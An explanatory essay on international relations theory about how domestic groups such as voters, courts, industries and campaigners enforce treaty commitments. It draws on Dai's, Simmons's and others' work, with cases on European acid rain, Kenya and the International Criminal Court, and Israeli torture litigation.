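# Domestic Constituencies as Enforcers of International Commitments

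## Why international commitments are hard to enforce from outside

An international commitment is a promise a government makes to other governments about its future behaviour, such as to cut a tariff, stop torturing prisoners or burn less coal. No outside body can force governments to keep most of these promises, yet they keep many of them. One explanation is that groups inside the country enforce the commitment. Its courts, campaign groups, legislature, voters and some of its industries may use the commitment as an argument or a legal claim, and penalise the government for breaking it. How much this explanation is needed depends on how much other governments can do by themselves, which varies greatly between kinds of promise.

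### Forms of commitment

A treaty is the most formal kind of international commitment. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the rules for making and ending treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever its title. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, put the number of treaties in effect at about 3,000 among several states and 27,000 between two.

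Signing a treaty does not normally bind a state to it. The state must also ratify the treaty, which means formally consenting to be bound, and it can choose not to. In most countries ratification needs a majority in the legislature, sometimes a larger one than usual, so domestic politicians have a say before the obligation exists. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *glossary of select depositary terms*.

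Governments also make promises that they do not intend as law. They usually do so in a declaration, a word negotiators often choose to signal that they are stating aspirations. The legal status of a declaration can change over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not binding at first, but the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) notes that its provisions have since become binding as customary law, the unwritten law based on what states do and accept as obligatory. Provisions within a treaty also vary in how firmly they bind. Lawyers distinguish "hard" from "soft" law, and Simmons explains that the difference often depends on whether the drafters wrote "must" or "should".

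Pledge and review falls between the two. Each state sets its own target and reports on it, and others examine the reports. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, requires each government to have a target and to report, but the government decides how large the target is.

A ratified treaty's effect in domestic law depends on the country's constitution. In the United States and many other countries, treaties become part of the law of the land (Chayes and Chayes 1993, *On Compliance*), so a litigant can at least try to rely on one in court. Other countries, which lawyers call dualist, require parliament to write the treaty into a domestic statute first. The encyclopedia article *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* gives Norway as an example, with its Human Rights Act of 1999. Until parliament acts, a judge in a dualist country has little to apply, even if the government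 has ratified the treaty.

Automatic incorporation also has limits. An American appeals court held in 1972 that Congress may denounce a treaty if it sees fit and that the other branches can do nothing about it. Many treaties also need domestic legislation in practice, even in states that incorporate them automatically. A state that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent has to change what power stations and motorists do, so the promise means little until the state has passed a law, written the regulations and set up a body to enforce them.

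### Reciprocity, sanctions and reputation

When a government breaks an international commitment, the other parties can seldom take it to court, because international tribunals generally need both sides' consent to hear a case. Most scholars who treat states as rational actors therefore look for agreements that are "self-enforcing". Simmons defines these as agreements that each party keeps as long as it gains more from continuing them than from ending them.

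The simplest way to sustain an international agreement is reciprocity, where each side complies only as long as the other does. It works when both sides value the future benefits enough to forgo a quick gain now. Sanctions impose a separate penalty, such as a trade embargo for a breach unrelated to trade. Chayes and Chayes consider them costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Sanctions also hurt poor and weak countries most, and only major powers can impose them alone, which makes sanctions less legitimate.

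Concern for reputation can discourage a government from breaking an agreement even if nobody acts to enforce it. Others may hesitate to sign new agreements with a government that has broken one, and Simmons reports the common argument that a treaty puts more of a state's reputation at stake than a political promise does. But a breach in one area may not hurt a government's reputation in unrelated ones, and reputation has less effect when behaviour is hard to observe or the parties expect few further dealings. Governments also have more than one reputation to maintain. A trade minister may want to look cooperative abroad and responsive to struggling factories at home, and breaking a tariff promise can make the minister look less cooperative but more responsive.

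Reciprocity and reputation both depend on somebody finding out about violations. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai observes that treaty systems differ enormously in how they monitor compliance. An international organisation carries out routine and special inspections under the Nonproliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, but human rights treaties have very little comparable monitoring.

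States can retaliate more easily against a broken trade commitment than against a broken human rights commitment. Suppose country A has promised to keep its steel tariff at or below 5 per cent but raises it to 25 per cent. Steelmakers in country B lose orders, know whom to blame and complain to their trade ministry, which can put a matching tariff on A's wheat. A's wheat farmers then have a reason to lobby against the steel tariff. Suppose instead that A has ratified a treaty against torture and its police torture A's own citizens. Nobody in B loses orders as a result, and B cannot sensibly retaliate in kind, since that would mean torturing people in B. Hathaway (2002) argues in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* that the cost of such retaliation is "low to nonexistent" because what a state does to its own citizens does not directly harm other states.

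The law rules out even a milder version of tit for tat. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties normally lets states suspend a treaty when another party seriously breaches it, but not provisions that protect the human person in humanitarian treaties. Foreign governments can still protest, cut aid or impose sanctions over torture, but they bear the expense and gain nothing material in return.

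How hard a commitment is to enforce from outside depends largely on who outside the country loses when the government breaks it, and whether they can retaliate against the violator alone. Armies have some reason to respect the laws of war because the enemy can retaliate in kind. A government that breaks its monetary commitments may frighten off investors even if no foreign government acts. Pollution commitments, like human rights commitments, are hard to enforce through retaliation, but for a different reason. If country B answers country A's extra emissions with extra emissions of its own, it also harms every country that kept its promise.

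### Compliance and treaty effect

*Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) adopts the standard definition of compliance, which is that actual behaviour conforms to prescribed behaviour. This definition leaves out why the behaviour conforms. A treaty's effect is the change in behaviour that would not have happened without the commitment, so a government can comply fully with a treaty that has no effect on its behaviour.

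If 100 drivers all travel at 55 miles an hour and the authorities set the speed limit at 55, compliance is 100 per cent, but the limit has changed nothing. If the authorities instead set it at 45, and 40 drivers slow to 45 while the other 60 slow to 50, compliance is only 40 per cent, but the average speed falls from 55 to 48. A researcher who ranked the two limits by compliance would wrongly conclude that the first was more effective.

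Even a real change in behaviour may fail to solve the problem. Chayes and Chayes note that the parties to the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high.

Compliance figures can be misleading because states choose which treaties to write and which to join. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrate this with a story about school orchestras. A school board member defending budget cuts attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears about equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals do not matter. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments that expect trouble keeping a demanding commitment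 tend to negotiate an easy one, which makes their compliance record look excellent.

A treaty may get credit for good behaviour that its members would have shown anyway. Researchers have statistical methods for dealing with this selection effect, all of them imperfect. Downs and colleagues propose first asking how "deep" an agreement is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Nobody can observe that alternative directly, so they suggest estimating it from the situation at signature or from the trend beforehand. By this test they rate the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals as shallow, since most of the cuts in emissions came before governments ratified it. However, a shallow first agreement is weak evidence that later ones will be shallow too. The protocol initially required a 50 per cent reduction, but by June 1990, according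 to Chayes and Chayes, the parties had agreed to phase the chemicals out altogether by 2000.

### Two rival accounts

The domestic explanation competes with two others. One is the managerial view of Chayes and Chayes, which holds that states mostly intend to keep their promises. Negotiation lets a government shape a treaty to its interests before it accepts the obligation. Once the treaty is in place, officials follow it as they follow other rules, because they do not have time to reopen every decision and would find an outright violation hard to justify. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that this general propensity to comply is an assumption. The opposite assumption, that states comply only when it suits them, is no easier to prove, because nobody can count all the occasions on which states could have broken a rule and did not.

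If states mostly mean well, something else must explain their failures, and Chayes and Chayes point to ambiguous rules, limited capacity and the time that change takes. World trade rules prohibited import quotas, for instance, so American lawyers under President Nixon invented the "voluntary restraint agreement", under which Japanese steelmakers limited their own sales to the United States. Whether this broke the rules is debatable. Limited capacity helps explain why, four years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals it covered. Most of the rest were developing countries without the staff or expertise to do so. Big social changes also take years, so measuring compliance at an early stage makes it look worse than it will turn out to be. The remedies that follow are clearer rules, better ways to settle disputes,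 openness, and money and technical help. Some noncompliance is tolerable, much as American police ignore drivers who go slightly over the speed limit.

Chayes and Chayes's argument is weakest for governments that never meant to comply. They admit that some states joined human rights treaties with no serious intention of keeping them, and technical assistance can do little in such cases. One of their own examples also gives their argument only mixed support. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although its missile defence treaty with the United States allowed such radars only on the periphery. The treaty survived, and the Soviets eventually agreed to remove the radar. But the United States had meanwhile tied the matter to progress on future arms agreements, which looks much like pressure.

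Downs and colleagues defend the enforcement view. They accept that compliance is generally high and punishment rare, but attribute both to the shallowness of most treaties. They argue that deep cooperation needs punishment, and show why with a model of two states that would each set tariffs of 100 per cent if left alone. Both gain from cutting tariffs together, but each gains more by cheating while the other keeps its word. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. Each state deters cheating by threatening to return to high tariffs for enough periods to wipe out the cheat's profit. A 5 per cent cut needs a punishment of two periods. Even with punishment that lasts for ever, the deepest cut the model can support is 37.19 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's pay-offs and 5 per cent interest rate, but the argument depends on the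 general pattern, which is that deeper cuts need longer punishment.

For evidence they turn to trade, where rules have become steadily stricter. Governments used formal sanctions only once in the history of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, started out in 1995 with retaliation that went ahead automatically unless every member objected or the offender gave way. (That machinery has since weakened: the organisation's appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019, and losing governments could then stall a ruling by appealing to a body unable to sit.)

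Oil tanker regulation is a more telling case because the managerial school claims it as a success. From 1954 to 1978, states tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. States then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. A missing tank is easy to spot, which supports the managerial school's emphasis on openness. But ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost the operator some $20,000. Easier detection and port sanctions began together, so the case cannot show what either would have done alone.

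Deep arms agreements without formal punishment exist. Downs and colleagues cite the START treaty, which cut the American and Soviet strategic warheads it covered by about 40 per cent. They argue that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the cuts may not have differed much from what would have happened anyway. That may well be right, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, since almost any deep treaty that survives without punishment could turn out to have been shallow.

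Neither account is much help to the prisoner in the torture example. His government knows what the treaty means and is able to stop the torture, and no foreign government has a strong reason to punish it. The domestic explanation still holds that a violator should face consequences, but from people at home, such as the voters in Dai's theory, who learn of a breach and turn against the government responsible.

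Domestic groups can also push a government to break its commitments. Downs and colleagues trace the most conspicuous violations of GATT to domestic industries that wanted protection from imports. In a recession, those industries will reward a politician for breaking the rules more than voters will punish him. Leaders know they may face this temptation, so in this account they set treaty penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can cheat when they badly need to.

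## What a domestic compliance constituency is and when it has power

A domestic compliance constituency is a group inside a country that gains if its government keeps an international commitment and can penalize the government if it does not. A political prisoner gains a great deal if his government respects a treaty against torture, but if he cannot vote, publish or sue, he has no way to penalize a violation. A bar association that wants the treaty respected and can take cases to court may be a compliance constituency. The group does not have to care about international law. A wheat exporter, for example, may support a trade agreement only because it wants customers abroad.

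An opposing constituency is a domestic group that loses from compliance and pushes for violation or delay. Most important commitments have one, because governments would have little need for a treaty to make each other do things that left no one worse off.

### Dai's argument

In *Why Comply?*, Dai (2005) set out the argument as a game-theoretic model, a mathematical account of choices that depend on what others choose. She developed it in a 2007 book, *International Institutions and National Policies*. She starts from the fact that countries comply with the same agreement to different degrees. In the book's chapter on *Compliance mechanisms* (2007), she adds that even when an international body publishes information about violations, other states often do not use it to reward or punish anyone. Pressure from other governments is therefore a poor explanation for the differences in compliance.

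Her argument begins with an agreement's domestic gains and losses. Under many agreements, governments face the same temptation to cheat each other as in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues. But each government may face a very different choice at home, because cheating helps some of its citizens and hurts others. It has to weigh the support it would lose from one group by violating the agreement against the support it would lose from another by complying.

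In Dai's model, a group's weight in this calculation depends on its electoral leverage and what she calls its informational status. Electoral leverage is how much the group can affect the government's chances of staying in office, and informational status is how well it can tell what the government has done. Even a large number of voters who would be furious about a violation make no difference if they never hear of it, while a small industry usually knows exactly what a new rule costs.

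International bodies can therefore influence governments without punishing them, chiefly by making violations easier for people at home to see. They do not have to find the violations themselves. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai 2002) compares treaty monitoring with the way the United States Congress oversees government agencies. Congress cannot watch every agency, so it relies on citizens and interest groups, which political scientists call "fire alarms", to complain when an agency's decision harms them. The victims of a treaty violation can often do the same with little extra effort, because they notice the harm anyway.

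The comparison has limits. Congress creates agencies and can take their powers away, while international organisations have much less leverage over the governments that negotiated them. Governments also decide how much monitoring a treaty will have, and they may not share the victims' interests. A government that mistreats prisoners has little reason to help them raise an alarm. Dai also notes that the people who can collect information about a violation cannot always use it to change behaviour. A village may know which factory is poisoning its river but have no influence over the ministry that licenses it.

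### A worked illustration

Suppose a government has promised to cut sulphur emissions. Foresters and lakeside towns would gain 10 units from the cuts, while power companies would lose 4 units by having to fit cleaner equipment. These numbers, and the formula below, are an illustration and not Dai's own model. Leverage runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a group's gain or loss the government feels politically. The government complies if:

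chance of detection × winners' leverage × winners' stake > losers' leverage × losers' cost

The losers' side has no term for detection because the power companies always know what the equipment costs them. If the foresters and towns have a 0.3 chance of detecting a violation and leverage of 0.4, the left side is 0.3 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.2. If the power companies have leverage of 0.5, the right side is 0.5 × 4 = 2.0. The government breaks its promise, even though the country's gains from keeping it would be two and a half times the cost.

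Suppose an international body now starts publishing each country's emissions, and the chance of detection rises to 0.6. The left side becomes 0.6 × 0.4 × 10 = 2.4, which is more than 2.0, so the government complies, even though nobody's interests or voting power have changed. The government complies only when the chance of detection exceeds 0.5, so a rise from 0.3 to 0.45 would not change its behaviour.

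Monitoring cannot make up for very low leverage. If the foresters and towns had leverage of only 0.1, the left side would reach just 1.0 even if they were certain to detect every violation. Groups in a country without competitive elections may be in roughly this position, unless they can penalize the government in another way, such as through a court or a strike.

### Acid rain in Europe

Dai applies her argument to acid rain, which forms when sulphur from burning coal and oil mixes with moisture in the air. In 1985, under the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, 21 countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. Most reported meeting the target, and some reported much steeper cuts, according to the *Introduction* (2007) to Dai's book. These results are surprising if governments look only at what they gain from each other.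 The cuts were expensive in the short term and much of the benefit went to other countries, so each government had a reason to leave the cuts to others.

Reciprocity does not explain the result well, because governments had no independent way to see who was cheating. The convention's monitoring programme measured only total pollution and did not verify each country's cuts. The compliance figures came essentially from the governments themselves.

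That helps Dai's case against the usual explanation, but it also makes acid rain a weak test of her claim about information. The convention could not expose a government that misreported its emissions. It did provide a base year, a percentage and a deadline, so a campaigner could at least compare the government's own figures with its promise. In *1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, Byrne reviewed the convention after 35 years and counted the empowerment of domestic stakeholders among its significant challenges.

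Dai looks to domestic politics to explain why countries behaved differently. She draws on studies of Britain, Germany, France, Norway and Czechoslovakia, as well as research on green parties and surveys of European opinion on the environment. Green parties matter to the argument because they give voters who care about pollution another party to vote for.

West Germany shows how a domestic group can push a government towards compliance, and how hard it is to credit the treaty for it. In the 1970s the government was reluctant to control pollution that crossed borders. In the early 1980s the Germans assessed the damage to their forests, and the government responded with strict rules at home and pressed for deeper cuts across Europe, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Summary Report No. 42*. *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe* reports that only about half of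 the sulphur falling on the country came from abroad, so cuts in German emissions directly protected German trees. But the government had turned towards strict controls before it made its treaty commitment in 1985, so much of the reduction would probably have happened without the treaty.

Britain did not join the "30 per cent club". In July 1985 a minister told Parliament that the government already aimed to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 per cent from 1980 levels, but only by the end of the 1990s, according to *Hansard* (1985), the official record of debates. Eight days later another minister objected in the House of Lords that the agreement took no account of the large cuts Britain had made before 1980 (*Hansard*, 1985). The British government had planned to move more slowly than the agreement required, and because it stayed out, it did not appear in the compliance figures. The good record of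 the twenty-one countries therefore partly reflects the selection effect.

The mechanism also leaves out victims who live in other countries. More than 60 per cent of the sulphur falling on Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands came from abroad. A Norwegian angler whose lake had lost its fish could not vote against the foreign governments whose power stations had done most of the damage.

Dai calls the acid rain case an illustration. It supports the view that domestic politics can explain compliance where reciprocity does not, but it does not measure how much of the 30 per cent reduction would have happened anyway.

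### What an agreement adds to ordinary lobbying

The idea of a compliance constituency is useful only if the agreement gives domestic groups something they lacked before, because groups such as foresters can lobby for cleaner air without a treaty.

An agreement can give domestic groups a fixed standard. Without one, a campaigner who wants lower emissions first has to argue about how low they should be. After 1985 she could point to a 30 per cent cut by 1993, which her own government had accepted. An agreement may also give groups better information, such as reports that governments must publish. Simmons argues that a ratified treaty can also put new subjects before the legislature and give litigants new law to cite.

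Sometimes an agreement creates the group's interest, as with the wheat farmers who oppose a steel tariff because they could lose their export market as a result. The foresters in the acid rain case already had a reason to act, so a treaty could at most make them more effective.

A group that supports a treaty is still an ordinary interest group if it would have pressed for the same policy, with the same success, had the government never made the commitment.

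### When democracy works against compliance

If voters can punish a government for breaking its word, democracies should be better than other states at keeping commitments. Dai (2006) reviews mixed evidence on this in *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance*. Several studies found that democracies do better on alliances, trade, investment or the environment. But Busch and Reinhardt (2002) found that democracies were less likely to comply with rulings under GATT, and Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) argued that they were less likely to fulfil security commitments to their allies. Simmons (2000) found that popular pressure made democracies less likely to comply with Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's agreement, which limits a government's power to restrict payments abroad.

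Dai argues that elections make politicians more responsive to their constituents, whatever those constituents want. Elections help compliance if the groups that favour it have more leverage and better information than the groups that oppose it, but make violation more likely if the opponents have the advantage.

Suppose, in the sulphur illustration, that free elections double the leverage of both sides. When the chance of detection is 0.3, the two sides go from 1.2 against 2.0 to 2.4 against 4.0. The government still violates the agreement, and its political reward for doing so doubles from 0.8 to 1.6. When the chance of detection is 0.6, the same elections double its reward for complying, from 0.4 to 0.8.

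In *Democratic Differences*, Rickard studied how democratic members of GATT and the World Trade Organization complied with their agreements from 1980 onwards. She argues that electoral competition also explains why some democracies comply more than others, because the nature of that competition depends on the electoral system. For example, a government whose majority depends on winning a few steel towns may protect steelmakers even if most voters would prefer cheaper steel.

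Dai's argument is easy to use in a circular way, because an observer can always infer from a government's compliance or noncompliance whether the compliance constituency was stronger than its opponents. To test the theory, researchers must measure leverage and information separately from the outcome, for example through earlier election results or opinion surveys. Dai's 2006 article illustrates her model with examples from economic and environmental policy but does not test it in this way.

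### When commitments mobilise opponents

In the sulphur illustration, the power companies did nothing when better monitoring strengthened the other side. Real companies would probably try to increase their own leverage. If they raised it from 0.5 to 0.65, the right side of the formula would rise to 2.6 and the government would go back to breaking its promise.

The political scientist Stephen Chaudoin examined this problem in a working paper that the blog Duck of Minerva discussed after Kenya's 2013 election. In his model, an international institution first decides whether to send a signal, such as announcing that a government is breaking its commitments. A group that favours compliance and a group that opposes it then decide simultaneously how hard to campaign. The chance that the government complies depends on how much effort the first group makes relative to the second.

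Chaudoin concludes that the signal is most useful when the two groups are about equally strong. Supporters who are already dominant hardly need help, and very weak ones will probably lose even if the signal makes them work harder.

A simple calculation, again not Chaudoin's own, shows why. Suppose that the chance of compliance equals the supporters' share of all campaigning, and that a critical ruling leads them to increase their campaigning by half while their opponents do not react. The chance of compliance rises from 50 to 60 per cent if the two sides started level, but only from 10 to about 14 per cent, or from 90 to about 93 per cent, if one side started far ahead. If the sides started level and the opponents also increase their campaigning by half, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

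Chaudoin's example is the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for mass atrocities. OpenGlobalRights' *Lessons from Kenya* recounts that Kenya ratified the court's founding treaty two years before its 2007 election, but the treaty did not prevent the violence after the vote, which killed more than 1,000 people. The court charged two leading politicians, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, over their alleged roles on opposite sides of that violence. Both then wanted to defeat the court and formed an alliance for the 2013 election. Kenyatta won the presidency, and the alliance claimed a majority of seats in parliament.

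To see how the charges had affected voters, Chaudoin compared Kenyatta's estimated vote share in different regions with the share that polls from before the charges would have predicted. The two figures differed very little where Kenyatta had started out very strong or very weak, but where he had started with moderate support, the charges appeared to lose him many votes. The court did turn some Kenyans against him, roughly where the model predicted, but it also gave him an ally and a cause to campaign on.

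Other research supports the idea that Kenyans' existing loyalties shaped how they saw the court. In *What Determines Perceptions of Bias toward the International Criminal Court?*, Dancy, Dutton and colleagues (2020) expected group attachments to drive attitudes to the court. Their survey found that members of Kenyatta's and Ruto's ethnic groups were more likely than other Kenyans to think the court was biased against Africans. Bower, in *Contesting the ICC*, describes how the resistance spread abroad, with several African states trying to suppress the case against Kenyatta and exempt sitting heads of state from the court's jurisdiction.

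The regional pattern has another possible explanation. Regions that were divided over Kenyatta probably had more undecided voters, and almost any bad news about a candidate will move more votes there than in a region where most voters have already decided. Polls from before the charges also cannot separate the effect of the charges from the effects of other events before the election, including the alliance itself. And a vote for or against Kenyatta is only an indirect measure of whether Kenya would cooperate with the court. Chaudoin later published a version of the study as *How Contestation Moderates the Effects of International Institutions*. Its *Replication data* (2018) cover 2010 to 2012, so they end before the 2013 vote.

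A reader of the Duck of Minerva post raised a more general objection. He argued that the fair comparison is with politics before the country joined the agreement, when the industries that benefit from a tariff are already highly organised and exporters are not. An agreement gives exporters a reason to organise, while the protected industries have little room to lobby harder, so compliance should become more likely even if the opponents fight back.

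The post's author agreed that this would follow if the opponents had little effort in reserve, but he saw no reason to assume that they defend a policy as hard as they can when nobody is challenging it. An industry that has lobbied for protection every year for decades may be close to its limit. Kenyatta and Ruto were not, since they joined forces only in response to the court's charges.

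## How ratified treaties help citizens make demands at home

Dai's model takes people's interests as given and focuses on how much they know and how much leverage they have. But people whose rights a treaty protects may not yet see their treatment as a violation, and may have no organisation to speak for them. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) set out a theory of how ratification can change this.

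She agrees with the sceptics that foreign governments seldom enforce human rights treaties, and that when they try, they tend to pick countries they can offend at little risk to themselves. In 2000, the 125 countries whose preferential trade agreements included human rights clauses had an average GDP of about $102 billion, compared with $469 billion for the 44 countries without such clauses. However, she thinks the sceptics have looked for enforcement in the wrong place. Governments negotiate human rights treaties with each other, but almost everyone with a stake in the result is a citizen of the country that ratifies.

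The theory concerns explicit promises, not moral standards in general. Customary law already prohibits torture, but the introduction to *Mobilizing for Human Rights* argues that a precise, voluntary promise creates stronger expectations.

### Agendas, courts and campaigns

Ratification can change a government's agenda even if the government already supports what the treaty requires. A government that opposes the death penalty may have avoided the subject because abolition would use up political capital. Once other states have drafted a protocol against the death penalty, the government has to decide whether to join, and abolition becomes a higher priority because silence starts to look like opposition to it.

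A treaty text can also break a deadlock. Suppose legislators have three rival bills on police detention, A, B and C. One majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, so each bill would lose to one of the others. A treaty gives the executive one clear proposal to put up against the existing law.

Simmons makes only modest claims for this channel. It works only for governments that ratify sincerely, and she expects it to affect legislation more than police conduct. It is also hard to test because it gives no clear prediction about whether presidential or parliamentary systems will change more overall. Presidents gain more from it because they often have little other control over the legislature's agenda, but prime ministers can more easily pass the laws that follow. She therefore expects larger but rarer changes in presidential systems and smaller but more frequent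 ones in parliamentary systems.

Courts are the second channel, since litigants can base claims on a treaty where judges can apply it. India ratified the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women in 1993. The next year, litigants asked the Supreme Court to make the government show what it was doing to end discrimination in personal laws, which govern matters such as marriage and inheritance. The government then had to explain how far it was complying.

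Litigation needs judges who are reasonably free of political control and people who know they have a claim. In Fiji, the women's movement has campaigned since the early 1990s to teach women about the convention. Some scholars doubt that even independent courts change much. Gerald Rosenberg argues that the American civil rights movement was succeeding anyway and that its court victories contributed little. His critics reply that lawsuits need few participants and can energise a campaign, as a successful case did during the Montgomery bus boycott.

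Simmons emphasises the third channel most, in which people organise to demand their rights. In her account, people multiply the value they place on a right by their chance of winning it, and are more likely to organise when the result is high. Ratification can raise both the value and the chance.

A ratified treaty raises the value of making demands by giving people a new way to understand their situation. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied indigenous women in Hong Kong who had trouble claiming property. They did much better when they based their case on the women's convention than when others could treat it as a family quarrel. Local activists and lawyers with international connections had translated the convention into terms that made sense there. Dai thinks international institutions mainly tell people what their government has done, while Simmons thinks they can also change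 what people believe they are entitled to.

Ratification makes citizens' demands more likely to succeed, partly because the government has already accepted the principle. Legislators who voted for the treaty find it harder to dismiss a demand that follows from it. A campaign based on the treaty may also attract people who care little about the right itself. Opposition politicians can use the treaty to embarrass the government, lawyers may take an interest in a new body of law, and businesses that depend on good foreign relations may prefer not to risk a dispute. Simmons describes this as turning a coalition for rights into a larger coalition for compliance.

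She acknowledges that such campaigns can provoke opponents, as the charges against Kenyatta and Ruto did, but she expects the campaigners to gain on balance.

### Why the middle should change most

In a stable autocracy, people have much to gain from a right to free speech or a fair trial but almost no chance of winning it. In a stable democracy, they would have a good chance, but they already have most of these rights, so they have little reason to organise for more. Simmons therefore expects civil and political rights treaties to have their largest effects in countries between the two, including those moving from one system to the other.

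The numbers below illustrate the argument and do not come from Simmons. Value ranges from 0 to 10, and the chance of success ranges from 0 to 1.

| Type of country | Before ratification (value × chance) | After ratification (value × chance) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable autocracy | 8 × 0.05 = 0.40 | 10 × 0.05 = 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Partly democratic or in transition | 5 × 0.40 = 2.00 | 6 × 0.50 = 3.00 | 1.00 |
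| Stable democracy | 1 × 0.80 = 0.80 | 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 | 0.15 |

As in Simmons's account, the treaty raises the value of the right most in the autocracy and the chance of success most in the democracy. Neither increase produces much mobilisation, because the chance of success stays low in the autocracy and the value of the right stays low in the democracy. In the regime between them, modest increases in both raise the expected value of mobilising by half.

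The result depends heavily on a treaty being able to do little to protect people from repression. If ratification raised the chance of success in the autocracy from 0.05 to 0.20, the total there would rise by 1.6, more than in the middle group. Simmons thinks this is unlikely because an autocrat who controls the courts and punishes protest can block most of the ways a treaty would help.

### Testing the theory across countries

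In 2001, when Simmons began her research, there was very little statistical work on human rights practices around the world. Simmons (2012), in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, lists what she measured:

| Rights | Measures |
|---|---|
| Civil and political rights | Fair trials, religious freedom, use of the death penalty |
| Freedom from torture | A scale of how much torture a government practises |
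| Women's rights | Girls compared with boys in elementary school, women compared with men in public employment, access to modern reproductive health care |
| Children's rights | Child labour, child soldiers, immunisation |

Simmons found that all four groups of rights improved after ratification by at least some measures, especially in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Regional treaties against torture showed a similar but weaker pattern. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012), in *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?*, describe the improvements as statistically significant but "relatively small in magnitude", and say that Simmons acknowledges this.

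The pattern fits the campaign channel best. If treaties worked mainly through agendas or courts, stable democracies with independent judges should have improved at least as much. But stable democracies had less room to improve on civil and political rights, so the comparison does not rule out the other two channels.

Simmons also had to account for the selection effect. Her models use influences on ratification that should have little to do with how a government treats its citizens, such as the country's legal tradition, its ratification procedure and how many of its neighbours have ratified. If countries that ratified for these reasons also improved their treatment of citizens, the treaty is more likely to be the cause. The method fails if the same influences affect rights in another way, as they may when governments in a region where many states are ratifying also copy each other's reforms.

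Several critics doubt that any such method can settle the question. A review in the journal Humanity, *Beth Simmons's realism*, praises Simmons's rigour but says that she can only assert correlation. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* points out that nearly every state has ratified the main agreements, so there are few non-ratifying states for comparison. Most states also have both domestic and international duties to protect the same rights, so it is hard to tell which made a difference.

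Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Some studies, including Hathaway's, found that countries that ratified human rights treaties had worse records than those that did not. Political scientist Yonatan Lupu re-examined this pattern with a method normally used to estimate the political positions of members of the US Congress from their votes. The Monkey Cage's *Do Human Rights Treaties Work* (2013) reports his conclusion that selection probably explains the link, because some kinds of states are more likely to join.

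Simmons later tested one step in her theory with an experiment, which avoids the selection problem. Between 2005 and 2011 she asked people in the United States and Colombia whether their country should limit psychological abuse of detainees even if this made it harder to collect intelligence. A random half of each sample also read that the Convention Against Torture, which their country had ratified, prohibited such abuse. Reading this raised the share who said yes from 56 to 67 per cent in the United States and from 37 to 50 per cent in Colombia. But the respondents were mostly from universities and international relations conferences, and probably respected international law more than the general public does. The experiment also measured only opinions, and people who agree with a rule may never act to defend it.

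### The Israeli torture case

Simmons's country studies include Israel, where litigation mattered more than elections. In 1987 an official commission approved "moderate physical pressure" in the interrogation of terrorism suspects. Security service interrogators shook detainees violently, tied them in painful positions and deprived them of sleep. Israel ratified the Convention Against Torture in 1991 but did not write it into domestic law.

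Israeli human rights groups and Palestinian detainees repeatedly challenged these methods in the Supreme Court during the 1990s. In 1997 the United Nations committee that monitors the convention concluded that they amounted to torture. In September 1999 the court ruled them unlawful. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, could still have authorised them by statute, but legislators would have had to vote openly for something that much of the world called torture, and they never passed such a law.

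The victory was incomplete, because the court accepted that an interrogator who used force in an emergency might still escape conviction by pleading necessity, and rights groups continued to report abuse. The convention's part in the ruling is also debatable. The judges relied mainly on Israeli law, which gave the security service no special power to use force, and mentioned the treaties in support, although Simmons describes the court as finding that the practices contravened Israel's obligations under the convention. The convention probably helped more by giving the petitioners an authoritative finding from abroad to use in court and in public.

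Many of the detainees were Palestinians from the occupied territories who could not vote in Israeli elections, so they had no electoral leverage, in Dai's terms. They could still put pressure on the government because an independent court would hear their case.

### What courts can prove

Statistical research gives some support to the idea that treaties work through domestic courts. Simmons cites work by Geoff Dancy and Kathryn Sikkink linking specific treaty commitments with many more domestic human rights prosecutions, and earlier work by Hunjoon Kim and Sikkink linking prosecutions with better human rights practices afterwards.

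Lupu argues that judges need evidence as well as independence. How much they can do depends on how hard it is to produce evidence that a court will accept and on the standard of proof. If a government closes a newspaper or bans a march, the order itself may prove what happened, but if the police torture a man in a cell, the only witnesses may be the victim and his torturers. Convicting an officer of a crime also requires stronger proof than overturning a ban.

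He therefore expected courts to enforce some parts of the same treaty better than others, and his results for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights matched this. Ratification was associated with greater respect for freedom of speech, assembly, association and religion, but not with less torture, killing, disappearance or political imprisonment.

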